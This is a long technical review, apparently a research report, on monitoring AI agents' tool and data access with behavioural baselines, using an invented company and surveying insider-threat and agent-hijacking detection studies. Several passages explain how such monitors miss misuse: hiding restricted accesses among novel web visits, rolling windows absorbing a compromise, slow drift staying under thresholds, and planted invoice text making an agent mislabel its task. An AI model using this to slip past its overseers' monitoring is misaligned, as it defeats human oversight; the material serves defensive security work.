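Suppose the research agent makes three new edges to systems as restricted as payroll. Their combined p-value is about 0.0001, which is clearly low enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose it also makes its usual 12 new edges, all to websites that nobody at Tarnfield has visited before. With no earlier uses, every actor is equally likely to be the first, so each of these visits gets a p-value of 1. The combined p-value for all 15 edges rises to 0.57, which is too high to trigger the alarm. If the 12 edges were instead to sites like the price list, their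 combined p-value would be 0.00005 even without the three restricted systems, and the agent would trigger an alarm on every ordinary day.

Tarnfield should therefore judge each new edge to an internal system separately, and it can also calculate a separate rate for these edges. Suppose that of the research agent's 12 new edges a day, only 0.05 are to internal systems and the rest are to the web. The agent's access to the company's own systems is then as narrow as the invoicing agent's, and three new internal edges in one day have a probability of about 0.00002. This doesn't solve the problem on the web, where the agent could send the customer list to a site that somebody set up yesterday, and Tarnfield would see a p-value of 1 and an ordinary number of new edges.

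## How well the method has worked on people and machines

Tarnfield's test days are invented, so they show how a score behaves but not how often it catches a real thief. The evidence on detection rates comes from tests on employees' accounts and computers. In most of these tests, researchers planted or simulated the attacks. The best detectors found most of the attacks, but simple rules sometimes did about as well. Few of the studies report how many false alarms a security team would have had to read each day.

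### Planted thieves in a real company

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes the data used in PRODIGAL, a research project for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The data came from about 5,500 people at a company the researchers were not allowed to name. Software on the workstations logged roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, or 5.5 million a day in total, including logins, file copies, emails and web visits.

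A separate team led by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote stories of insider crime based on real cases. It chose employees whose normal work fitted each story and added the bad actions to their logs. About 8 in every 10,000 user-days (one person's activity on one day) contained planted actions. The researchers learned which ones only after they had produced their results.

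In September 2012 the main story was about three colleagues who steal company secrets to start a rival firm. The month had 98 bad user-days, spread over 13 people. Each detector ranked all the user-days from most to least suspicious, and four of them did as follows:

| Detector | AUROC | Bad days in top 500 | In top 1,000 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General detector, each person against their own days | 0.970 | 3 | 11 | 72 |
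| General detector, each person against everybody that day | 0.863 | 20 | 26 | 57 |
| File activity only | 0.881 | 17 | 33 | 54 |
| Hand-built detector for a ringleader | 0.806 | 43 | 46 | 48 |

The general detector looks for unusual combinations of many measurements. The file detector checks only a few, such as the share of file activity that involves removable drives. The hand-built detector looks for someone who recruits colleagues to help steal, so it adds up the file activity in each person's network of direct chat contacts.

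The general detector with an own-history baseline clearly has the highest AUROC of the four, but a team would have to read 5,000 user-days a month, or about 167 a day, to get its 72 hits. A team that could read only 1,000 a month, or about 33 a day, would find 11 bad days with it and 33 with the much simpler file detector. The hand-built detector has the lowest AUROC because it ignores every day that doesn't fit the pattern it was built to find, yet it is easily the best for a team that can read only 500 a month. Even then, more than nine in ten of the days the team read would be harmless.

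The planted thieves copied files to removable drives, which is what the file detector measures. A similar detector for web activity had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, because the scenario involved little web use. The hand-built detector may also have had an advantage, since its designers and the CERT team both drew on the same guide to insider crime.

Results from later months suggest that the September ranking was partly luck. *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning (PRODIGAL)* (Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips, 2017) reports results for 16 months with many other scenarios. Twelve different detectors ranked first at least once, and the one that ranked first in September and October 2012 never did so again. The simple file detector ranked first in one month.

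A security team can't know in advance which detector will work best on the next thief, so the project combined the detectors into a single score. The combined score's monthly AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, typically within about 5% of that month's best detector. These are probably the project's most realistic results, because picking the best detector requires already knowing the correct answers.

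Performance also depended on the kind of misuse. In one instance of an employee taking files before leaving the company, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.9994. For an employee with a grudge who used the manager's computer to visit questionable websites, which is more like the use of a stolen credential, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 in three attempts.

### Which new logins deserve an alert

If Tarnfield raised an alert for every first use, its research agent would trigger more than 4,000 alerts a year. *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies* (Powell, 2019) addresses the same problem for system administrators, who often have good reasons to log in to a machine for the first time. Its data covered four weeks of real logins by 78 privileged accounts.

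Powell draws one graph per account per day, with machines as nodes and logins from one machine to another as edges. Unlike a bipartite access graph, it can contain chains. The method then has four steps:

1. Measure each machine's place in the graph, for example how many machines connect to it, how many edges its egonet has, and how long a chain of logins starts from it.
2. Compress these measurements into fewer numbers, using all of the account's daily graphs.
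3. Try to recover the original measurements from the compressed ones. This works well for machines that the account uses in a typical way and badly for odd ones.
4. Raise an alert if a machine is new to the account and its error is among the largest.

Powell considered OddBall for this job but rejected it because daily login graphs typically have only dozens of nodes and did not follow the power laws that OddBall needs.

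Powell simulated attacks using all 16 patterns in which an intruder could move through two to five machines without going back or entering the same machine twice. When all the machines were new to the account, the better version of the method caught 98% of the attacks and flagged 1.6% of harmless new logins. When the intruder also used one familiar machine, that version caught 96% and flagged 2.2%. Flagging every new login would catch all of these attacks but also flag every harmless new login. If the 2.2% rate held for Tarnfield's research agent, its alerts would fall to fewer than 100 a year.

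There is reason to doubt that the result would hold for AI agents. The method had the most trouble with fans, in which an intruder logs in to several machines from one central machine, and an agent's egonet in an access graph always has that shape.

The other reason is how Powell chose the models. Models that used all 13 measurements generally caught fewer than a quarter of the attacks for most patterns. Powell therefore searched hundreds of smaller models for each account, kept those that did best against the 16 patterns, and reported their results on those same patterns. This shows a good model existed for nearly every account, but a security team would have to choose one before knowing what the intruder will do.

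Hopper, a system described by Ho and colleagues in 2021, analyses whole paths of logins. It identifies the user who started each path and looks for cases where that user switches to another account and reaches a machine that their own account couldn't access. The test used 15 months of Dropbox data containing more than 780 million logins. Hopper caught 94.5% of over 300 attacks, nearly all of them simulated, with fewer than nine alerts a day. Earlier methods would have raised almost eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number.

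A small team could manage nine alerts a day. Hopper produces so few partly because it flags only activity that looks like an intruder moving between machines, so it would not flag a clerk or an agent misusing their own access.

### When a simple rule does as well

*ADSAGE* (Garchery and Granitzer, 2020) compared a neural network with rules that need almost no learning. One rule flags a login if the user has never logged in from that computer. The network's inputs are the user, the computers, the time and the user's earlier activity. The researchers trained it on real logins mixed with fake ones, in which they replaced the real computer with one the user had never used.

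They tested both on real Los Alamos logins that included a security exercise. The five test days had 27.7 million logins by almost 12,000 users, and 587 of the logins belonged to the hired attackers. The measure assumes that a team investigates a fixed number of the most suspicious users each day, and it averages recall over every number up to a limit:

| Limit on users investigated a day | Rule: unfamiliar source computer | Neural network |
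|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| 4,000 | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| 12,000 | 0.890 | 0.877 |

The differences are too small to matter. Neither method did well at a realistic workload. Few companies could investigate even 100 people a day, let alone 1,000.

The rule worked better with the computer a login came from than with the computer it reached. That may be a quirk of the exercise, because the attackers worked from very few machines, as Powell mentions when discussing earlier work on this data. Still, it is consistent with the Drift thefts, where unfamiliar network addresses were among the best clues. An access monitor for agents should probably record where each call comes from as well as where it goes.

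The network did better on a synthetic dataset from CERT, which imitates the records of a large organisation. With a limit of 400 users a day, it averaged 0.81 on logins, compared with 0.63 for a rule that flags any computer other than the user's own. But its results varied so much between runs that the true advantage could be close to zero.

Web browsing was much harder, probably because people, like Tarnfield's research agent, visit new websites all the time. At the same limit, a rule that flags every new website scored 0 and the network scored 0.05. An older graph method that uses the timing of visits scored 0.31.

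### Layoffs as a stand-in for attacks

*Insider Threat Event Detection in User-System Interactions* had no confirmed attacks to test on, so it used layoff announcements, on the theory that layoffs make some employees more likely to harm their employer. The data covers 22 years of work by 10,253 engineers on 1,729 software components.

The method first finds groups of engineers who tend to work on the same components. Each week, it links engineers who used the same component and measures how many of the links cross between groups. A week far from the median counts as an anomaly.

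The headline result is an F1 score of about 85.7% when the researchers judged half a year at a time. F1 combines precision and recall, and it equals twice the number of correct detections divided by that same number plus all mistakes. The test period had only four layoffs, so the score fits three correct half-years and one mistake:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{2 \times 3 + 1} \approx 0.857$$

One more mistake would have lowered it to 75%. Counting engineers or links did worse than flagging half of the periods at random.

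The method may not have detected anything dangerous. The company started moving to other software for storing its code around 2010, and all four layoffs came between 2011 and 2013, so the move itself may have changed who worked with whom. The engineers who stay after a layoff also presumably take over components from those who leave, which would look the same in the graph whether or not anybody was stealing.

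### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used machine learning to find intruders, despite many years of research. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to those it has already seen. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from ordinary activity, so it has to treat anything unfamiliar as a possible attack.

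Most unfamiliar activity has nothing to do with attacks, because people change jobs, start projects and make mistakes. Powell agrees that "novelty does not imply malice". Sommer and Paxson add that detection errors are unusually harmful in security, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed attack can do great damage. They also describe a "semantic gap", in which a detector flags activity as unusual but the analyst needs to know what happened and whether it matters.

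They also complained about the lack of good test data, and the complaint still applies to the studies here. The PRODIGAL results come from 2012 to 2014, and the engineers' records end in 2014. The version of CERT's synthetic data that Garchery and Granitzer used has only one example of each of five crimes. They point to another study of CERT's data that reported an AUROC of 0.99, but it used only a small part of the data and relied on knowing whether an employee would later quit. A third study caught 86% of threats with a false positive rate of 20%, or about 200,000 false alarms for every million events.

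Planting attacks in real logs avoids the problems of synthetic data, but the logs may already contain real attacks. The PRODIGAL researchers assumed that all of the company's real activity was harmless, so if a detector had found a real thief, they would have counted it as a false alarm.

One answer to the main argument is to look for a narrow type of attack. Sommer and Paxson themselves recommended this, and Hopper, which Paxson helped to develop, does it. But a team then needs another detector for every other type of misuse.

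Another approach is to create the missing examples. Garchery and Granitzer train their network to tell real logins from fake ones, and Google's Facade uses mismatched pairs in the same way. This makes the learning easier but doesn't answer the objection, because the fake logins are only unusual and aren't examples of theft. The network therefore learns only which computers a user is likely to use.

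In practice, it is better to treat a high score as a reason to investigate. The PRODIGAL team wanted only starting points for an analyst. In October 2012, the planted thieves worked in two groups of three, and for each group at least one detector ranked a member among the 31 most suspicious of about 5,500 users. Starting from that person, an analyst could probably have found the other two through their messages.

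The newest work tries to reduce the effort of reviewing detectors' output. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections on a computer interact. Researchers have reported nearly perfect accuracy for detectors that use these graphs, but companies have been slow to adopt them. Zheng and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the effort of interpreting the output was a key obstacle.

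One earlier system had a language model write a report on the flagged activity. The model described routine system monitoring as an intruder's reconnaissance. On one dataset, its report assigned only 3 of the attack's 16 known traces to the right stage.

Zheng and colleagues also give the model a description of what is normal on that particular system and a running record of the findings it is already confident about. Their system recovered more of the attack traces overall and placed them more accurately, at a cost of a few dollars for a day of logs. The description of normal behaviour helped most. A baseline can therefore help to pick out unusual activity and then help a person or a model understand it. The system assumes that the period used to learn normal behaviour contained no attack.

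### Conditions for success

These methods worked best on accounts whose work was fairly regular, even if it varied somewhat from day to day. The activity of Powell's administrators varied so much that an older method, which judged each day's graph as a whole, flagged about 25% of harmless days. Judging one machine at a time reduced false positives to around 2% of new logins. Scoring each new edge rather than the whole day may likewise work better for an agent with varied tasks.

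Four weeks of history was enough to show the habits of most of the administrators, about the same as the 28 days in Microsoft's SharePoint test. The number of active days matters too. Powell had to leave out 14 of the original 92 accounts because they had too little login activity. An agent that runs only at the end of each month would have too little activity for years.

Comparing people with their peers helps when there are many peers and they behave alike. In the September 2012 test, comparing each person with everybody else on the same day put 20 bad days in the top 500, while comparing each person with their own history put 3 there. But a shared job title is not enough. When Powell compared the administrators with one another, the false positive rate averaged 59%. High staff turnover can cause similar trouble, because people new to their jobs keep opening things they have not used before.

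All of these methods also need somebody to check the alerts. Powell expected the login detector to be one signal among several, and the PRODIGAL team planned for an analyst to review its results. At Tarnfield, Ana could check the invoicing agent's first-use alerts between other jobs, but the research agent's alerts would need a much better filter or a full-time analyst.

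## Keeping a baseline valid when the agent changes

Four weeks of logs were enough to show the habits of most of Powell's administrators, but an AI agent may change within that time. Its owner can give it a new model or new instructions at any time, and a baseline built from last month's logs then describes how the agent used to work. All Tarnfield figures here are invented.

### Chance variation

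Even an unchanged agent behaves differently from run to run, because a language model's next step is partly random. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and booking a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so every difference between runs came from the model.

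Yagubyan compares two runs by counting the additions, removals and replacements of tool names needed to turn one run's list into the other's. Dividing this count by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. The average was 0.87, and a model typically produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences in ten runs. The arguments of the calls were less similar, at 0.69. These results are fairly good news for an access graph, which depends more on which tools the agent uses than on how it words its requests. But a graph like Tarnfield's, which takes table names from the arguments, would probably be a little noisier than one would expect from the 0.87 average.

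Vague requests made the agents' tool use less consistent. The similarity of tool sequences was 0.79 for vague tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.89 for clearly specified ones.

Chance variation tends to be larger in longer tasks. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models on the same coding tasks several times. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 17.7% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Daily totals vary less because long and short runs partly cancel out. If an agent does six independent tasks of similar length a day, those figures fall to about 7% and 28%. A 60% jump in daily calls would then be obvious for the Claude agent, at about eight standard deviations, but less clear for the Llama agent, at about two.

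### New models, settings and instructions

The best measurements of how much a new model changes an agent come from Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*. They analysed 143,209 runs of coding agents. For one comparison they used 110 shared tasks and the same surrounding software:

| Model | Average actions per task |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 |
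| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 |

The changes follow no trend that a security team could use to predict the next release. Opus used 30% fewer actions after two releases, then returned to its original level. GPT's number of actions barely changed at first, then fell by nearly half.

A fall in an agent's call volume is also a problem. If an update cut its daily calls from 50 to 26 and the alert threshold stayed at 65, an attacker could add 39 calls a day without triggering an alert.

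Badertdinov and Golubev also tested how often their method finds differences by chance. They split one agent's runs into two halves and compared them on six measures of behaviour. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.8% of the splits, while pairs of different models with almost identical success rates differed on that many 96.7% of the time. Changing the model therefore changes behaviour well beyond ordinary variation, even when the success rate stays almost the same.

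The effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks and checks its work, matters about as much as the version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions per task at low effort and 54.4 at "xhigh". The setting can change without a company choosing it. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), users who had never set an effort level moved to xhigh automatically with the release of Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* also warns that the same level can mean a different amount of thinking on another model.

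A new model may also use different resources. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports that four models made about the same number of calls to their current environment, between 13.07 and 13.81 per task. But GPT-5.4 looked up records of earlier work only 0.14 times per task, compared with 6.41 times for GPT-5.5. If an agent switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, its access graph would show a rarely used archive suddenly becoming one of its busiest resources.

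New instructions have similar effects. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested four agents on 80 coding tasks, using old and revised versions of written guidance. Each revision called for something specific, such as a command or file. The revised guidance raised the share of runs in which agents took the required action by 23 percentage points on average. Old instructions can also work differently on a new model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* cautions that lines such as "If in doubt, use [tool]", written for models that used tools too little, can make Claude Opus 4.6 use them too much.

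### New tools, tasks and surroundings

A new tool can change how an agent reaches data it already used. In Badertdinov and Golubev's comparison, Opus 4.7 made 90.5% of its file reads through a dedicated reading tool in Claude Code, but 5.5% in more general software where it could type commands directly. A graph with a node for each tool would show a move between the two as a large change in behaviour, while a graph with a node for each file might show no change. This is another reason for Tarnfield to use tables and folders as its resources.

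An agent's workload can change while the agent stays the same. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes Zara, an agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The number of interviews nearly doubled between March and September 2026. A baseline of total calls would have flagged this growth as a change in behaviour, but a baseline of calls per interview might not have.

Some changes are temporary. When something in the environment changed, the agents in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* went from an average of 10.72 rounds of tool use per task to 12.70, then fell to 11.21 by the fourth affected task. An agent that remembers its work can also change through practice, with no release date to mark the change. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) became faster and cheaper over five repeats of a task as it stored what it had learned.

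### Changes that appear in no log

A company can log its own updates but must rely on the model's provider to report others. Zara's owner used models with fixed version names, so the provider's three public launches during the study changed nothing in production. The researchers used the launch dates as a placebo test to check that their methods didn't detect changes where there were none.

A model's behaviour may change even when its version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in which an effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of the eight in June. The researchers concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference. This is a single case, and the experiment tested how the model judged other models' work, so it doesn't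 show how much an agent's tool use might change.

Other reports of hidden model changes offer weaker evidence. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of hidden changes at the provider, but chance could explain it just as well, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively, when asked the same thing again.

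The evidence on all these causes is thin, and most of it comes from coding or simulated tools. None of these studies followed an office agent's access to a company's own systems for several months, which is the evidence Tarnfield would most like to have.

### Can a baseline settle?

In *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, Hirschberg (2026) writes that models, prompts and tools change weekly or even daily, too fast for a fixed baseline to keep up. A strict baseline then produces alerts after every update, while a loose one lets real attacks through. Whitelaw makes a similar case in TechRadar, contrasting agents with people, who are "creatures of habit". Both conclude that agents need their own kind of baseline. Both also work for companies that sell behavioural monitoring, Hirschberg as chief technology officer of ARMO and Whitelaw at Exabeam.

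The opposite view is that an agent with a narrow job is more regular than a person. An invoicing agent doesn't go on holiday, get promoted or help out in another department. Amazon's cloud business treats "stable production agents" as an ordinary category in its monitoring guidance, though it also sells the monitoring software. Some of the best evidence comes from Yagubyan, an independent researcher, who found that agents given clear tasks mostly used the same tools in the same order. Even agents with dozens of tools can rely on only a few. In *GenericAgent*'s sample of Claude Code activity, four tools accounted for 92% of the calls.

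Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, offer some support to both sides. They measured 318 features of agents' actions and language, and kept the 79 that were consistent across runs and tasks and distinguished one model from another. These features formed stable profiles after they controlled for the task and the surrounding software, but the profiles shifted between generations of models.

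Most likely, a narrow agent is regular between updates and can change abruptly when one arrives. None of these studies measured people doing the same work, so it remains unproven whether the agent is more regular than a person. For a baseline, the time between updates may matter more than the agent's regularity. Zara had three releases that affected its behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The first gap was 95 days, long enough to build a four-week baseline and use it for two months. The second was 13 days, too short to build one.

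Security teams are divided on how well they maintain baselines for AI agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey published in November 2026 by Abnormal AI, a vendor of behaviour-based security software. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining these baselines, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. Roughly half had baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user logins.

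About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. This seems inconsistent with the answers about agents, unless respondents were thinking mainly of older software such as scheduled backups. The survey is reasonable evidence that many teams are still working out what is normal, but it measures confidence, so it doesn't show how well any baseline works. A vendor also benefits from both worried and satisfied customers.

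### Rolling windows

Teams usually keep a baseline current by calculating it from a fixed number of recent days, dropping the oldest day as each new one arrives. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends establishing the baseline with two to four weeks of data. After that, it suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

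Suppose Tarnfield's reporting agent makes 50 calls a day, with a standard deviation of 5. An update raises this to 80, where it stays. An alert requires a score above 3. On the first day, the score is (80 − 50)/5 = 6 with any window. Each later day adds another 80 to the window, which raises both the mean and the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of the days in the window are at the new level, and they vary as much as the old days did, the score is

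$$z = \frac{30(1-p)}{\sqrt{25 + 900\,p(1-p)}}$$

The 25 under the square root is the ordinary daily variance, and the other term is the extra variance from having two different levels in one window.

| Day after the update | 7-day window | 28-day window | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.03 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

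The 7-day window alerts on one day, the 28-day window alerts on three, and the fixed baseline alerts every day until somebody changes it. The 28-day window's third alert is so close to the threshold that ordinary variation could remove it.

If the 30 extra calls come from a harmless update, one alert is better than three. But if they come from a thief, the numbers are the same, so the theft counts as normal under the 7-day window after one day. If Ana is away that day, nobody may notice. Changing the window's length doesn't solve this, because a window that adapts quickly to an update adapts just as quickly to a compromise.

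Longer windows have another drawback. Two weeks after the update, half of the 28-day window comes from before the update and half from after it. The mean is 65 calls and the standard deviation is nearly 16, so the agent could make 112 calls without an alert. The limit before the update was 65, so a thief who arrived at this point could make far more calls undetected.

Keeping flagged days out of the baseline can slow the acceptance of a compromise. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), which covers people and devices, uses a recent window of, for example, 14 days. It leaves flagged events out until somebody has judged them, then restores the harmless ones and excludes the malicious ones permanently. With this rule, the reporting agent would score 6 every day until someone at Tarnfield checked it. The drawbacks are that the alert doesn't go away by itself and that Ana could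 still approve a theft by mistake.

Quarantine doesn't help if no day is unusual enough to flag. Suppose daily calls rise by one each day, from 50 to 80 over a month. Ignoring chance variation, the 28-day window's score never goes above 1.7. A fixed baseline would produce an alert on day 16, when daily calls reached 66.

A simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) shows the same benefit of a fixed reference. Over 300 steps, an agent gradually moved from low-risk tools to riskier ones without breaking any rule. Low-risk tools made up 72% of its first 50 calls and 26% of its last 50. Its score against a fixed record of its early behaviour rose modestly, from 0.15 for the early calls themselves to 0.22.

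Tarnfield could use the rolling window for daily alerts and also compare each month with a fixed baseline that it replaces only after a review. The review takes time, but it ensures that someone looks at a slow change before it becomes part of the fixed baseline.

### A reset at each logged change

If the company knows when it changed the agent, it can start a new baseline on that date, which avoids weeks of mixed old and new behaviour. However, it will have almost no baseline at first. With AWS's training period of two to four weeks, the baseline for an agent that changed once a month would be in training at least half the time.

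*Recursive Governance* (2026) closes this gap by having the company suspend the agent when a new model version arrives. The company discards the old baseline and puts the agent back to work only after building and validating a new one. This is safe but expensive, and Ana would have to process the invoices herself in the meantime.

Testing can shorten the interruption. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running an agent repeatedly on the same task while keeping its model, settings, tools and starting memory fixed. The spread of results gives a first estimate of normal variation. Tarnfield could run 30 old invoices ten times each over a weekend, using a copy of its database. It would learn little about how the agent handles invoices unlike those 30.

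*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that needs no live systems. It replays recorded cases with a new model and supplies the old tool results. The test isn't well suited to finding new edges, because if the new model tries to open a table that the old one never opened, there is no recorded result to return.

A complete reset also discards useful information. A new model might search the invoice table twice as often, but that doesn't explain why it would access payroll records. Tarnfield should therefore reset the baseline for call counts but keep the list of resources the agent has used. After an update, the agent's first use of a resource not on that list would still produce an alert, and somebody would have to decide whether the update explained it.

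Hirschberg suggests three checks for that decision: whether the change matches a recorded update, whether the agent's other behaviour stayed the same, and whether its use of computing resources is within normal limits. The kind of update matters as well as its timing. In one of Hirschberg's examples, an agent takes on a new access role two hours after a change to its prompt. The timing fits, but a new prompt doesn't normally require new permissions, so the team should investigate.

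Tarnfield can use the same reasoning to distinguish legitimate new access from suspicious access. If the company adds a currency-conversion tool on Monday, it should expect the invoicing agent to use the exchange-rate table for the first time that day. If the agent also reads payroll data for the first time that day, that read needs another explanation. An attacker who can change the agent's instructions may also leave an entry in the change log, so each entry should show who approved the change.

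### Agents with no history

A newly deployed agent has no past, and the new-edge rate is no help because everything it opens is new. It can borrow a baseline from agents of the same class and rely on it less as its own logs grow. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* does this for new users and devices, based on categories such as a person's role. A simple version is

$$\text{baseline} = \frac{n \times \text{own average} + k \times \text{class average}}{n + k}$$

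where $n$ is the number of days of history and $k$ is the number of days before the agent's own average counts as much as the class average.

Suppose Tarnfield deploys a second reporting agent that makes 80 calls a day, when the average for its class is 50. With $k = 10$, its baseline is 60 after five days and 72.5 after 30. Its first days would look unusual, which is useful if the agent was compromised from the start but a false alarm if it just has more reports to write.

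The class has to match the agent well. Badertdinov and Golubev tried to identify agents by how the agents explored, edited and tested code. Given a behaviour profile from one set of projects, they picked the correct combination of model, settings and software from 111 options on the first attempt 85.1% of the time. Differences in the tasks may have made this easier, but the result still suggests that two agents with the same job but different models may not belong in one class. Narrower classes fit better but contain fewer agents, and many companies will have only one agent in each.

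If the profile is kept for the deployed agent, as Hirschberg also recommends, each new copy of that agent starts with its history. An entirely new type of agent has no history, so its profile has to start from test runs or a written list of what the agent needs.

### Baselines for each task

An agent with several jobs may not have one normal number of calls per day. Suppose the invoicing agent makes 12 calls for each invoice and 40 for each supplier statement, which it reconciles at the end of the month. A day with six invoices takes 72 calls, while one with three invoices and three statements takes 156. The second day looks like theft if Tarnfield checks only the daily total, but normal if it compares each invoice with other invoices and each statement with other statements.

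*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) compares every step with a set of acceptable runs of the same task. Drift begins at the step after which the agent no longer follows any of these runs. The set needs to include several routes because Yagubyan's agents often found more than one, and even a harmless new route counts as drift. The framework also allows for an agent that returns to normal steps and then drifts again, so a monitor shouldn't close a case just because the latest calls look normal.

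Dividing the history by task leaves fewer examples of each task. If the agent reconciles statements for only two suppliers a month, collecting 28 examples will take 14 months. The task labels must also come from a reliable source. If the agent chooses its own label, text planted in an invoice could cause it to label the job as a statement reconciliation, which would allow it 40 calls instead of 12.

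### Comparison with the declared scope

A company can write down what each task should need instead of learning it from the agent's past behaviour. Processing an invoice needs mail and the five tables in the invoice database, so payroll is out of scope on the agent's first day and after every update, however often the agent reads it. Pogorelec notes that judging an agent's activity may require knowing what someone asked it to do and whose permissions it used. A declared scope records the first of these in advance.

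The main difficulty is keeping the declaration accurate. Someone has to update it whenever the agent gets a new tool or a new kind of work, and people under pressure may add everything the agent could conceivably need. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes taking regular, versioned snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, and monitoring the agent against the behaviour the company originally assessed. Snapshots would at least show when a scope had grown and by how much.

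A scope also needs limits on volume, or the agent could copy the whole invoice table while staying within its scope. Tarnfield can set these limits from the agent's own history, separately for each task, and review them after updates. The research agent is harder to restrict because its scope has to include most of the web, although it can exclude payroll and nearly every other internal system. Tarnfield would still need a baseline for how much data the agent sends to the web.

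## What experiments on agents' tool calls have found

Tarnfield can't tell from published experiments how often an access monitor would catch its agents misbehaving. Most experiments train a detector on sessions labelled as attacked or harmless, then test whether it can tell new sessions apart. In these tests, detectors usually identify attacks much better from the text of the tool calls than from metadata, although some of the best results probably come from quirks in the test data. Only a few detectors learn mainly from an agent's normal runs, and none of the tests appears to follow a deployed agent for weeks.

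### Metadata and content

Zavrak made the clearest comparison of metadata with content. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In these sessions, agents use 34 tools for 80 tasks, such as setting alarms, managing files and searching databases. Of the attacks, 7% change what the agent sends to a tool, 11% change what the tool returns, and 82% change both.

Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. This task-disjoint split kept test tasks out of training. Some detectors received only metadata, including a numerical fingerprint of each call's arguments, and others received numerical summaries of the text.

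With metadata alone, a graph neural network (a neural network that combines each call's data with that of linked calls) had an average AUROC of 0.64. The result varied a lot between the three splits Zavrak tried, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Detectors that read the content did much better on RAS-Eval, but less well on a second dataset, ATBench:

| Detector reading content | RAS-Eval: AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | ATBench: AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
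|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 0.917 | 77% | 11% | 0.762 | 64% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 87% | 13% | 0.743 | 65% | 31% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 97% | 19% | 0.784 | 61% | 21% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 93% | 7% | 0.758 | 64% | 27% |

Only the graph neural network uses the links between calls. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and like logistic regression they use only the average and maximum of each number over the session. They did at least as well as the graph neural network on RAS-Eval, so the text seems to matter far more than the graph.

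Most of these attacks leave the agent's choice of tools unchanged. They are much more like Tarnfield's altered bank account, which metadata can't reveal, than the payroll read, so the AUROC of 0.64 is weaker evidence against access monitoring than it may seem. The detectors also learned from labelled attacks and had no single agent's past behaviour for comparison, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent's own history would reveal its use of a new resource or a stolen credential.

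The content results may also overstate the detector's performance. In 93% of the attacks, the benchmark altered a tool's response, which the detector then read, so it could have learned to recognise tampered text without learning how a hijacked agent behaves. It could also have learned to recognise the language model, since all the attacked sessions came from one, glm-4-flash, while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak checked that metadata couldn't identify the model, but the model's writing style might.

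ATBench has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions, with 2,084 tools. The sessions are short, typically two or three calls, and the attacks are subtler. Even the detector with the highest AUROC flagged a fifth of the harmless sessions and missed almost 40% of the attacks. Zavrak also merged the two datasets and added harmless sessions from a third source, which raised XGBoost's AUROC to 0.986. But the third source contained no attacks, so a detector could score well just by recognising where a session came from.

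### How a detector memorises tasks

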